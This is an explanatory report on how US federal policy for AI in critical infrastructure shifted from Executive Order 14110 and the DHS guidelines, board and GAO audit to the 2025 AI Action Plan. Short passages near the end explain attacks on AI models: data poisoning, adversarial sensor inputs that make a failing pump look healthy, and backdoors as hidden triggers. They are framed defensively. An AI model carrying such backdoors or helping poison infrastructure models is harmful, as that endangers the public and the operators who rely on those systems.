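# How US policy on AI in critical infrastructure changed from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

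## What the 2023 Biden order required and what Homeland Security issued under it

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed federal agencies to assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in each sector of critical infrastructure, which includes power grids, water systems, banks and other essential services. Agencies also had to write safety guidelines and work towards making them binding. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes the adoption of AI, urges infrastructure owners to use it for cyber defense and proposes a national center for sharing warnings about AI security threats.

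### Infrastructure, its overseers and the reach of an executive order

US law defines critical infrastructure as the systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors, including energy, water, financial services, health care and transportation. Private companies own and run much of this infrastructure, so the federal government can seldom fix a weakness on its own. It can advise the owners, offer them money or other help, or issue regulations where Congress has given an agency that power.

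At least one federal department or agency, called a sector risk management agency (SRMA), leads the government's work with each sector. The Department of Energy, for example, leads for the energy sector. Nine SRMAs cover all 16 sectors, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. SRMAs are the sectors' day-to-day federal contacts, and Congress added to their duties by statute in January 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates across sectors, because a long power cut soon affects water pumps and hospitals too.

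An infrastructure company can use AI in its offices or in its operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes such as opening valves or switching circuits. In the office, AI may draft letters, answer customers or sort security alerts, and a mistake usually wastes time or loses money or data. A mistake in OT can injure people or cut off a service. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, later guidance for operators from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, gives two examples of the risks in OT. The model of an industrial process can drift over time, and AI can create a way to bypass a plant's safety procedures. Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's secretary of homeland security, made a related distinction for airlines, as Runtime reported in *Foxes guarding the henhouse*. He said an airline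 could use AI to spot maintenance problems, but putting it in charge of routing could be a very bad idea.

Biden set his policy through an executive order, which is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. An executive order can tell agencies how to use their existing powers but can't give them new ones, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. A final regulation is harder to undo because the agency normally has to go through a new round of rulemaking.

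### Section 4.3, step by step

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Section 4.3 covers infrastructure and cybersecurity, and nearly every step in it had a deadline. The deadlines in the table run from the signing, except the one for the mandate step, which runs from the day DHS published its guidelines.

| Step | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks of AI in each sector | Lead agencies and infrastructure regulators | 90 days (late January 2024), then at least yearly |
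| Publish a report on best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks in financial institutions | Treasury Department | 150 days (late March 2024) |
| Write AI risk guidance into safety and security guidelines for owners and operators | DHS | 180 days (late April 2024) |
| Take steps to mandate those guidelines, or parts of them | National security adviser and White House budget director, with the agencies | 240 days after the guidelines were complete (late December 2024) |
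| Set up an AI Safety and Security Board | DHS | None |
| Try out AI that finds and fixes flaws in government software | Defense Department and DHS | 180 days for the pilots, 270 for the reports (late July 2024) |

The sector risk assessments came first because the rest depended on them. Each agency had to examine how using AI might make its sector more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and consider remedies. CISA had to look for risks that cross from one sector into another. The agencies delivered their first assessments on time, though GAO later found that none was complete.

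DHS then had to write guidelines that drew on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST had issued the framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organization that builds or uses AI. Infrastructure companies did not have to follow the resulting DHS guidelines.

The mandate step was the only part of section 4.3 that could turn advice into obligation. Its wording is cautious. It directs officials to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" towards mandating the guidelines, or "appropriate portions thereof", through regulation or other suitable action, and it sets no date by which any rule had to take effect. The order's definition of "agency" also excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.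 Biden only encouraged these agencies to consider rules of their own, so a mandate for parts of the electricity, nuclear and telecommunications industries would have depended on commissions he had not ordered to act.

The timetable was also tight. DHS published its guidelines on April 29, 2024, so the 240-day period ended on December 25, less than four weeks before the next inauguration.

Section 4.2 of the order was meant to impose binding duties on AI developers, but it did not set rules for how infrastructure operators such as water utilities and hospitals could use AI models safely. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a much lower threshold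 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

Section 4.3 covers AI's potential to improve US cyber defenses as well as its risks. Under 4.3(b), the Defense Department had to run a pilot on national security systems and DHS had to run one on other government systems, using tools such as large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to find and repair vulnerabilities. Each department also had to report which vulnerabilities it had found and fixed.

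CISA ran the DHS pilot from late 2023 to early 2024 to test whether security products that use AI detect vulnerabilities better than products that do not. Its report was ready for the White House on July 26, 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order. CISA tested the tools in a controlled environment and during security assessments of federal networks. Its main finding was that AI served best as a supplement to existing methods, according to *CISA Releases Findings from its AI Pilot Program on Detecting Critical Vulnerabilities* (JD Supra). The pilot considered only products available by the end of 2023. By July 2026, the leading models had shown a "remarkable ability" to find and exploit security flaws, according to *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (Mayer Brown, 2026).

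### The April 2024 guidelines

DHS (2024) announced the guidelines, *Mitigating AI Risk: Safety and Security Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, on the Monday after the 180 days ran out. CISA led the writing. Industrial Cyber reported in *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* that the guidelines open with CISA's analysis of the sector risk assessments and then advise owners and operators.

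CISA had already sorted the risks into three categories in December 2023, when it sent the lead agencies guidance for their assessments:

- Attacks using AI. Someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical attack or a cyberattack on infrastructure. An attacker might, for example, use it to trick employees into revealing sensitive information.
- Attacks targeting AI systems. Someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it acts harmfully.
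- Failures in AI design and implementation. Nobody attacks anything. Poor planning, construction or operation of an AI system makes it malfunction or behave in ways its owner did not intend.

The order emphasized AI that operators deploy, but the categories also cover attacks carried out with AI, which can harm a pipeline company that uses no AI itself.

The guidelines also describe how the sectors were using AI. The lead agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses, which CISA grouped into ten categories: operational awareness, performance optimization, automation of operations, event detection, forecasting, research and development, systems planning, customer service automation, modeling and simulation, and physical security. Most of the AI in use was predictive, which means it used past data to estimate or classify something. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code,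 was only beginning to change that. Operators had mainly adopted AI for functions that were already partly automated. They used it less for forecasting, optimization and simulation, where outputs are more uncertain or the logic is more complex, and the agencies expected its use in complex operations to come later.

DHS based its advice on the four functions of the NIST framework. "Govern" means building an organization whose leaders take responsibility for AI risk. "Map" means working out where the company uses AI and what could go wrong there. "Measure" means finding repeatable ways to track the risks, and "manage" means acting on the most important ones. Some of the remedies the lead agencies had proposed were ordinary security practices, such as checking suppliers, planning for incidents and training staff. Others were specific to AI: validating data and models, keeping people in charge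 of automated processes, and setting rules for how employees may use AI.

Some of the guidelines would have been easier than others for a regulator to turn into rules. An inspector can check whether an operator keeps human oversight of an automated process or has an incident plan that covers AI, but it is much harder to check whether the operator has built a culture of risk management. The guidelines also treat AI risk as dependent on context and leave each operator to choose the measures that fit its own use. The order's phrase "appropriate portions" left room for regulators to make only some of the guidelines mandatory.

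There was a serious case for binding requirements. When a utility fails, its customers and neighbors bear much of the damage, so a company weighing only its own losses will tend to spend too little on prevention. Voluntary advice also appeals most to companies that already take security seriously. The Biden administration was moving toward requirements outside AI too. GAO lists minimum requirements for risk management among the principles of a national security memorandum on infrastructure that the White House issued in April 2024. The case for waiting was that operators still used AI for fairly modest purposes, and a rule written for the predictive tools of early 2024 could have suited later systems badly. The order's yearly assessments would have partly addressed this problem by giving agencies a regular occasion to notice that the technology had changed.

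### The AI Safety and Security Board

On April 26, 2024, three days before the guidelines appeared, Mayorkas named the members of the AI Safety and Security Board. The order made the board an advisory committee, so it could recommend ways to improve security, resilience and incident response where infrastructure uses AI, but could not require anyone to follow them.

SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists 22 board members, 13 of whom headed large companies. Ten of the 13 were technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. The other three led Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defense contractor Northrop Grumman. Three members held public office: the governor of Maryland,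 the mayor of Seattle and the White House science adviser. The remaining six came from civil rights groups, research institutions and other nonprofits, and included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The board had no chief executives of electric utilities, water companies, banks or hospitals, which is odd for a body concerned with infrastructure.

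Members praised the board. Arvind Krishna of IBM said AI could analyze threat information on a large scale, and Wiley argued that any such board needed a civil rights perspective because infrastructure determines who can get goods and services. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software company AppOmni who was not a member, predicted in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that the board would spread knowledge of how AI systems work and give DHS, infrastructure companies and AI developers a place to exchange information.

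Thacker worried about the conflict of interest. Several members sold access to closed models, whose inner workings the developer keeps private, and they stood to gain if the board advised against open models on safety grounds. Meta, then one of the best-known developers of open models, had no seat. Mayorkas had deliberately left out social media companies, telling reporters that their business was not central to the board's concerns, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. He also said he had felt "no hesitation" about choosing Altman.

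The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a former Google employee and a critic of the large AI companies, was blunter: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." Runtime also noted the lack of academic critics like her and doubted that companies with billions invested in AI would recommend substantial limits on its use. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* also described corporate executives as dominating the board. Mayorkas argued that the board needed the people who build the technology because they know it best and decide how it develops. DHS would have had difficulty getting that knowledge elsewhere in 2024, when it was still trying to hire its first 50 AI experts, but a board with so many sellers of AI was badly placed to judge when an operator should not buy it.

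The board first met in early May 2024. Mayorkas said afterwards that members regarded civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel" of safety, as GovCIO Media reported in *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. Members also named practical obstacles, including the lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security and companies' reluctance to share information within their own industries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*.

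### The November 2024 framework

DHS published the board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, on November 14, 2024, nine days after Trump won the presidential election. The April guidelines had addressed owners and operators, who often buy AI they did not build and cannot fully inspect. The new framework divided responsibilities among five groups across the whole supply chain and recommended measures to each in up to five areas: securing the environment AI runs in, designing models responsibly, governing data, deploying systems safely and monitoring the results.

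DHS asked cloud and computing providers, whose data centers run the models, to vet their hardware and software suppliers, control access, protect their buildings and watch for unusual activity. It asked AI developers to follow "secure by design", the principle that the maker builds security into a product from the start rather than leaving it to the customer. It also asked them to evaluate dangerous capabilities in their models, test for bias and weaknesses, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. DHS used softer wording for AI-generated content, which developers should identify where this was technically feasible and "commercially reasonable", as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted.

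Owners and operators had much of the daily work. They were to examine each proposed use of AI before buying, keep suitable human oversight, protect customer data, include AI in their incident plans and keep backup systems. DHS also wanted them to test AI after deployment and share data on its performance, because a developer may never see how a model behaves inside a working plant. Universities, consumer advocates and other civil society groups were to help with standards and research. Governments were to use AI responsibly and advance standards through law and regulation.

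DHS and the board also ranked possible harms by scale, according to Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard*. The lowest level was damage to a single asset that impairs service to a local population. The next two levels were harm to a whole sector, then harm that spreads between sectors. The highest level was nationally significant harm, such as widespread danger to the public or serious help with making weapons of mass destruction.

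The framework was voluntary, and companies that ignored it faced no penalty under it. It was also less closely tied to regulation than the April document, because the order's step for making guidance mandatory applied to the guidelines for owners and operators, not to the board's recommendations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, instead classes AI in safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, and developers must meet legal requirements on risk assessment, traceability and human oversight before they sell it. Morrison Foerster judged the American framework more practical because it offered each group steps it could take at once, while companies still had to work out what the European requirements meant for their systems.

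The board's critics could find some support in this result, though the order had never empowered the board to produce anything else. Amodei welcomed the provisions on testing models and securing developers' internal systems. According to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*, Mayorkas told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the drafting and that all 23 members of the board, which had 22 in April, backed the recommendations. He expected the members to adopt the measures in their own organizations and so persuade others to follow.

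Trump had already promised to repeal the order the board was based on. Mayorkas hoped that the new administration would keep the board, as FedScoop reported in *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*, and he was confident that the framework would last. Baker McKenzie also thought the framework was more likely to survive than the board, because industry had contributed so much to it. Mayorkas did not predict which policies Trump would adopt, calling that choice "the president-elect's prerogative" in Transport Topics' *Homeland Security Department Releases AI Framework* (2024).

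## The sector risk assessments, their audit, and the January 2025 rescission

GAO began auditing the first sector risk assessments in February 2024, the month after the lead agencies delivered them. It published the results on December 18, 2024, a week before the mandate step was due and about a month before Biden left office.

### What the auditors found

The audit, GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), covers 17 assessments by the nine SRMAs, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO used federal guidance to identify six activities that every such assessment should include, and checked the list with DHS and other experts. It then judged whether each assessment had addressed each activity fully, partly or not at all.

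| Activity | Fully addressed | Fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify the uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | 17 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those remedies to the risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Every agency described how its sector used AI or might use it later, and nearly all listed remedies. One assessment proposed backup systems and kill switches in case an attacker compromised an AI system, and another proposed tracking the sources of the data used in AI models.

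The agencies had much more trouble assessing the risks themselves. GAO treats a risk as having four parts: a threat, a vulnerability, the likelihood that the threat can exploit the vulnerability, and the impact if it does. Most assessments covered threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one covered likelihood. No agency combined likelihood and impact to measure the level of risk.

Suppose, for example, that a water utility uses AI to dose chlorine and to answer billing questions. A dosing failure would cost $10 million and a billing failure $100,000. If billing fails twice a year, it costs an average of $200,000 a year. If dosing fails once in 20 years, it costs an average of $500,000 a year, and the utility should deal with it first. If dosing fails once in 1,000 years, the average is only $10,000 a year, and billing should come first. The order changes at one dosing failure in 50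 years, so the utility can't rank the two risks without estimating how likely a dosing failure is. It might reasonably give extra weight to a failure that could poison people, but it would still need some idea of how often to expect one.

GAO thought the remedies were weak partly because the agencies had not yet worked out how serious each risk was. One agency wrote that there were multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not say what they were. Another listed remedies for attacks that use AI without linking them to particular risks.

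GAO checked only whether each element was present, not whether an agency had found the right risks, so an agency could have earned a better mark by guessing at probabilities. GAO also withheld the sectors' names because the information could be sensitive, so outsiders can't use the audit to compare the energy and water assessments, for example.

### The agencies' reasons and the reply from DHS

The agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses or risks in their sectors. CISA officials expected the shortage of historical data to continue because the technology was still new.

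Incomplete DHS guidance probably explains more of the gaps in the assessments than scarce data does. Most agencies had followed DHS's 2023 template, which did not cover the main things the assessments lacked: the likelihood of a risk, the level of risk, and a match between remedies and risks. An agency with little data can still rank risks roughly and say how unsure it is, so scarce data is a weaker excuse for leaving out likelihood altogether.

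CISA had already started to fix the problems. It briefed the agencies in May 2024 on plans for the next round, held two workshops in July and issued a new template in August. CISA used it to ask agencies to match remedies to specific uses of AI and to quantify some aspects of risk, for example with percentages or rankings. The template still did not fully cover likelihood, and the November framework dealt only with impact. CISA planned more guidance and a workshop that November for the sectors it led, but it did not say whether the other agencies would get the improvements.

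GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly fill the remaining gaps in its guidance and template and share the result with every SRMA. DHS agreed and promised the extra guidance by March 31, 2025. It expected the agencies to finish their second assessments by the end of January 2025, so the guidance would have arrived two months too late for that round.

### Two orders in one week

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. His Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), lists it among dozens of Biden's actions on subjects from climate policy to ethics rules. The opening section criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but gives no reason specific to AI. The order also required two White House policy directors to review agency actions under the revoked orders and gave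 the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which deals only with AI. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not mention critical infrastructure. It commissioned the AI Action Plan and set up a three-step review:

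1. Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security had to look at every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order.
2. With the agencies, they had to identify any that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way.
3. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. Where that took time, they had to grant whatever exemptions were available.

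The order called for revising two White House budget office memoranda on the government's own use and purchase of AI within 60 days, but it did not name any of the infrastructure documents.

The administration justified the rescission in a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which called the Biden requirements for companies that develop and deploy AI "unnecessarily burdensome" and argued that they would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The fact sheet also credits the January 23 order with revoking Executive Order 14110, but Trump's formal notice to Congress, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), confirms that Order 14148 had already done so. According to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025), companies had been asking the government to focus on specific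 risks and work out how existing laws already applied to AI.

This criticism fits some parts of Biden's order better than others. The reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models applied directly to companies, and the mandate step could have led to rules for infrastructure owners. The sector risk assessments, however, were the responsibility of federal agencies. The agencies consulted industry in preparing them, but the assessments didn't require a utility to do anything.

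GAO's findings could be used to argue for or against the rescission. If no agency had measured AI risk in its sector, regulators had a poor basis for deciding which safeguards to require, and stopping before they wrote any rules avoided the cost of complying with bad ones. But the gaps GAO found could be fixed, and DHS had agreed to fix them. Ending the yearly assessments made it less likely that anyone would soon have the evidence to write a good rule or to decide confidently that none was needed.

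### What was due, and what lapsed

The deadline for steps to mandate the DHS guidelines fell in December 2024, while Biden was still president, but his officials do not appear to have announced any binding requirement. A week before the deadline, GAO still described the guidelines as something that owners and operators "can follow". Officials could have met the deadline with internal work that never became public, but any such work lost its basis when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025.

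The second assessments were due around January 29, 2025, nine days after the revocation. It is unclear whether any agency submitted one. The requirement had ended by then, and GAO's later update on its recommendation does not mention a second round. That omission is weak evidence that none were submitted, since an agency could have finished early and the contents might have been too sensitive to publish.

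Order 14148 revoked Biden's order but expressly preserved the agencies' statutory authority, so a regulator that could set pipeline safety rules before January 2025, including rules on the use of AI, could still do so afterwards. The law that Congress passed in January 2021 still requires SRMAs to assess risks to their sectors. They can include AI in those assessments, but they no longer have to write the separate annual report on AI that Biden required.

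Neither of Trump's January orders withdrew the voluntary April guidelines or the November framework by name. Companies could keep using both, although the review under Order 14179 gave agencies a way to revise or drop them. Officials no longer had to work towards making the guidelines mandatory. The NIST framework behind the guidelines predated Biden's order and did not depend on it.

The AI Safety and Security Board ended in two stages. On January 20 the acting secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. His letter referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first, Reuters reported. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter asking the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified people. The letter to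 Noem accepted that every president is entitled to his own advisers but called the dismissals, with no replacements ready, "brash and shortsighted".

DHS then abolished the board itself, effective March 7, 2025. The board had lasted less than a year. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites a February order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and lists seven other bodies that ended with the board. The notice contains no criticism of the board's work on AI.

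The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, one of the seven others, was probably a greater loss to infrastructure companies. It gave these companies and federal agencies a legal framework for confidential talks about security. DHS proposed a replacement for the partnership framework in July 2026, after its removal drew a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

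### The recommendation that stayed open

GAO still listed its recommendation as open in 2026, although the order it concerned had been rescinded in January 2025. DHS had moved its target date for the recommendation from March 31, 2025, to March 31, 2027.

DHS blamed the delay on a review of National Security Memorandum 22, which Biden issued on April 30, 2024. The memorandum, which is not specific to AI, revised federal agencies' roles in managing risks to infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024). It also confirmed the 16 sectors and their lead agencies and made CISA the national coordinator. After Order 14110 was rescinded, DHS seems to have treated this general system as the remaining route for guidance on AI risks.

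Trump ordered the review on March 18, 2025, in Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. The order gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to review all critical infrastructure policies and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The memorandum is one of four documents the order lists for review. The order does not direct agencies to stop carrying out the memorandum in the meantime, but DHS told GAO that it had paused implementation in accordance with the order. GAO recorded the same explanation from CISA in April 2025 for a separate recommendation.

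DHS did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026, and it said agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out the work. The order's other deadlines slipped as well. It had called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and, later, a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and hostile risks to infrastructure. The register could supply some of the measurement that GAO found missing, although the order does not require it to cover AI. As of March 10, 2026, the policy documents the order required were still not available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

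Order 14239 also says that state and local governments, and even individuals, are best placed to manage preparedness. This makes some sense for infrastructure, because local officials often know a water system's weak points better than federal officials do. But AI risks would be a hard place to start. The Congressional Research Service notes that some states had declined to help DHS list critical assets, in several cases saying they lacked the expertise to model the effects of failures in complex systems. Assessing AI in a power grid requires similar skills, and a failure may spread across state lines.

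### The energy pilot that disappeared

Trump's changes also removed some plans to use more AI. On January 16, 2025, four days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity. Section 6 called on the government to speed up the development and deployment of AI and to explore how AI could protect critical infrastructure. It ordered an energy-sector pilot, run by the Energy Department with DHS and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (Federal Register, 2025). The pilot was to start within 180 days of the end of DARPA's 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. It could include finding vulnerabilities, installing fixes automatically and spotting malicious activity in office networks or OT, and the Energy Department had to assess the results.

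Trump amended the order on June 6, 2025, with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). It replaced Biden's entire section on AI with a shorter one.

| Task in Biden's order | Trump's replacement text |
|---|---|
| Run a pilot of AI for cyber defense in the energy sector | Removed |
| Set up a Defense Department program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense | Removed |
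| Give priority to funding for new datasets for cyber defense research | Removed |
| Open existing datasets to academic researchers | Kept, due November 1, 2025 |
| Give priority to research on secure AI systems, AI-written code and related topics | Removed |
| Handle flaws in AI software through agencies' existing vulnerability programs | Kept, due November 1, 2025 |

Trump's version keeps Biden's opening sentence about AI's potential to transform cyber defense almost word for word, but drops the next sentence, which called for using AI to protect critical infrastructure.

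The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) said the change turned AI work towards managing vulnerabilities "rather than censorship". Biden's section on AI contains nothing about censorship or online speech, and finding vulnerabilities was one of the suggested uses of the energy pilot. The deletion is better explained by the fact sheet's more general charge that Biden micromanaged technical decisions that departments could make for themselves, with a clearer view of their budgets. On that view, the Energy Department could still run a pilot if it thought one worthwhile, but it no longer had to run one or assess the results.

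## What the July 2025 AI Action Plan says about infrastructure, and the reactions

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote it with David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, who was acting as national security adviser. They drew on more than 10,000 public responses, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET. The plan, which is not an executive order, recommends actions that federal agencies have to carry out with the tools they have. Trump signed three executive orders to go with it, on permits for data centers, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the AI the government buys. None of them was mainly about protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks.

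### Slow adoption as the problem

The administration argues that slow adoption now holds AI back more than any shortage of models or tools, especially in large, established organizations. Its main example of a lagging critical sector is health care. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), attributes the delay to distrust or poor understanding of AI, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks. As a remedy, it proposes a "try-first" culture across American industry.

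Regulatory sandboxes would be one way to build that culture. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some normal rules relaxed. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would enable the sandboxes, and participants would commit to sharing their data and results openly. NIST would also bring together companies, agencies and researchers in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. They would develop national standards for AI systems and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

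The standards work partly resembles Biden's order. A hospital with no accepted way to test a diagnostic tool has good reason to delay using it, and a shared standard could remove that reason. Measuring productivity is less useful for safety, because a tool that saves time every day can still occasionally fail in dangerous ways. The administration partly addresses this elsewhere in the plan, where it recommends building test sites for AI in secure, real-world settings and describes evaluations as a way to measure AI's reliability in regulated industries.

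The administration says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" and asks the White House budget office to work with every agency to repeal or revise rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The review includes guidance documents as well as regulations, so it could cover the voluntary DHS guidelines of April 2024, although the plan does not name them. Under the plan, NIST would also delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. CSET pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The deletions would not change the framework's four functions, on which DHS based its guidelines.

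### Protecting infrastructure, and protecting its AI

In most of the plan, "infrastructure" means the data centers, chip factories and power plants that AI companies need. A shorter passage covers the security of critical infrastructure. The administration argues that as AI gets better at writing software, it becomes more useful to both attackers and defenders. It says many infrastructure owners have little money but can use AI defensive tools to "stay ahead of emerging threats". Those tools, and any other AI the owners install, then become targets too.

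For that reason, the administration wants all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" to be secure by design and able to detect changes in its own performance and signs of tampering. One of the two kinds of tampering it names is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. For example, if a water utility trains a model to recognize failing pumps by their vibration, an attacker could teach the model to ignore a real fault by labeling those vibrations as normal in the training records.

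An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to fool a trained model. Even if the utility trained its model on good data, an attacker who changes a few live sensor readings can make a failing pump look healthy. Checking the training data won't catch this, so the utility needs independent evidence, such as a second sensor or an employee who listens to the pump.

The plan's statement on secure design uses the word "should," and none of the recommended actions would make private owners follow it. A separate passage covers secure-by-design AI, but the two recommendations there concern the Defense Department's own AI frameworks and a standard for the intelligence agencies.

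The plan would give infrastructure owners more help with vulnerabilities. DHS would issue and maintain guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and federal agencies would share what they know about AI flaws through existing channels. DHS would also lead the AI-ISAC, a proposed center for sharing warnings across all sectors.

Other recommendations prepare for AI systems failing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, would work with industry to include AI in incident response teams' standards, methods and portable equipment. CISA would add AI to its response playbooks, and agencies' security chiefs would have to consult their chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI where appropriate. The consultation requirement would apply to federal officials, so a power company could adopt the practice but would not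 have to.

CAISI would also lead a review of adversary countries' AI in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. CAISI would look for foreign influence and security flaws, including backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system or hidden triggers that change how it behaves. Separately, CAISI would work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks such as cyberattacks.

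### Section 4.3 and the plan compared

| | Section 4.3 of Biden's order | Trump's Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses risk | Lead agencies and regulators, for each sector every year; CISA across sectors | CAISI, for advanced models and for adversaries' AI |
| Guidance for owners | DHS guidelines on the safe and secure use of AI | DHS guidance on AI vulnerabilities and threats |
| Binding duties for owners | None at first; officials had to take steps towards a mandate | None, and no step towards one |
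| Deadlines | For nearly every step | None for the infrastructure security actions |
| Advisory body | AI Safety and Security Board | None |
| Help with cyber defense | Pilots on government systems | Encouragement to use AI tools, and shared information on threats and flaws |

The change in who assesses risk may matter most. Biden's sector assessments covered AI from any maker, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would examine powerful models and foreign ones. If a less powerful American model drifted and started adding too much chlorine to drinking water, it could fall outside CAISI's review. The sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) could still catch the problem under their general legal duty to assess sector risks, but the plan does not mention them. In the plan's favor, testing models can produce evidence that the first sector assessments lacked, since they did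 not measure the level of any risk.

The plan's three pillars, which contain all its recommendations, never mention operational technology (OT) or industrial control systems, but some readers assumed that they did. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* described the plan as urging owners to protect their OT. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, by Shane Tews (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, listed managing complex OT among the uses the plan recommends.

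The statement on safety-critical AI is broad enough to include operational technology (OT), since AI that opens a dam's gates is safety-critical on any ordinary reading. But the administration did not define "safety-critical" or address the questions plant engineers would ask first, such as which actions need a person's approval and how to run the plant by hand if the AI fails.

### Supporters and critics

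CSET described the early reaction as largely positive, perhaps because the plan adopted so many ideas from the public responses. It also noted that the proposals focus on the near term, which it did not see as necessarily a weakness.

*Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, from the free-market think tank R Street, praised the administration for treating cybersecurity as a condition of progress in AI rather than "a mere compliance exercise or technical footnote". R Street counted more than 90 policy goals in the plan and thought its success would depend on whether agencies followed through. Tews liked the plan's admission that AI is both a defense and a risk. She also supported planning for AI incidents, because even the most reliable systems can fail and neither companies nor governments have good tools for handling the risks.

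Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the plan's lack of a "dedicated pillar for security and trust" was a fundamental blind spot. R Street would answer that all three pillars include security measures, which is true and probably better than confining them to one. Bardenstein's criticism is stronger where no agency is responsible for security. For example, nobody has to make sure that the AI a water utility buys is secure by design.

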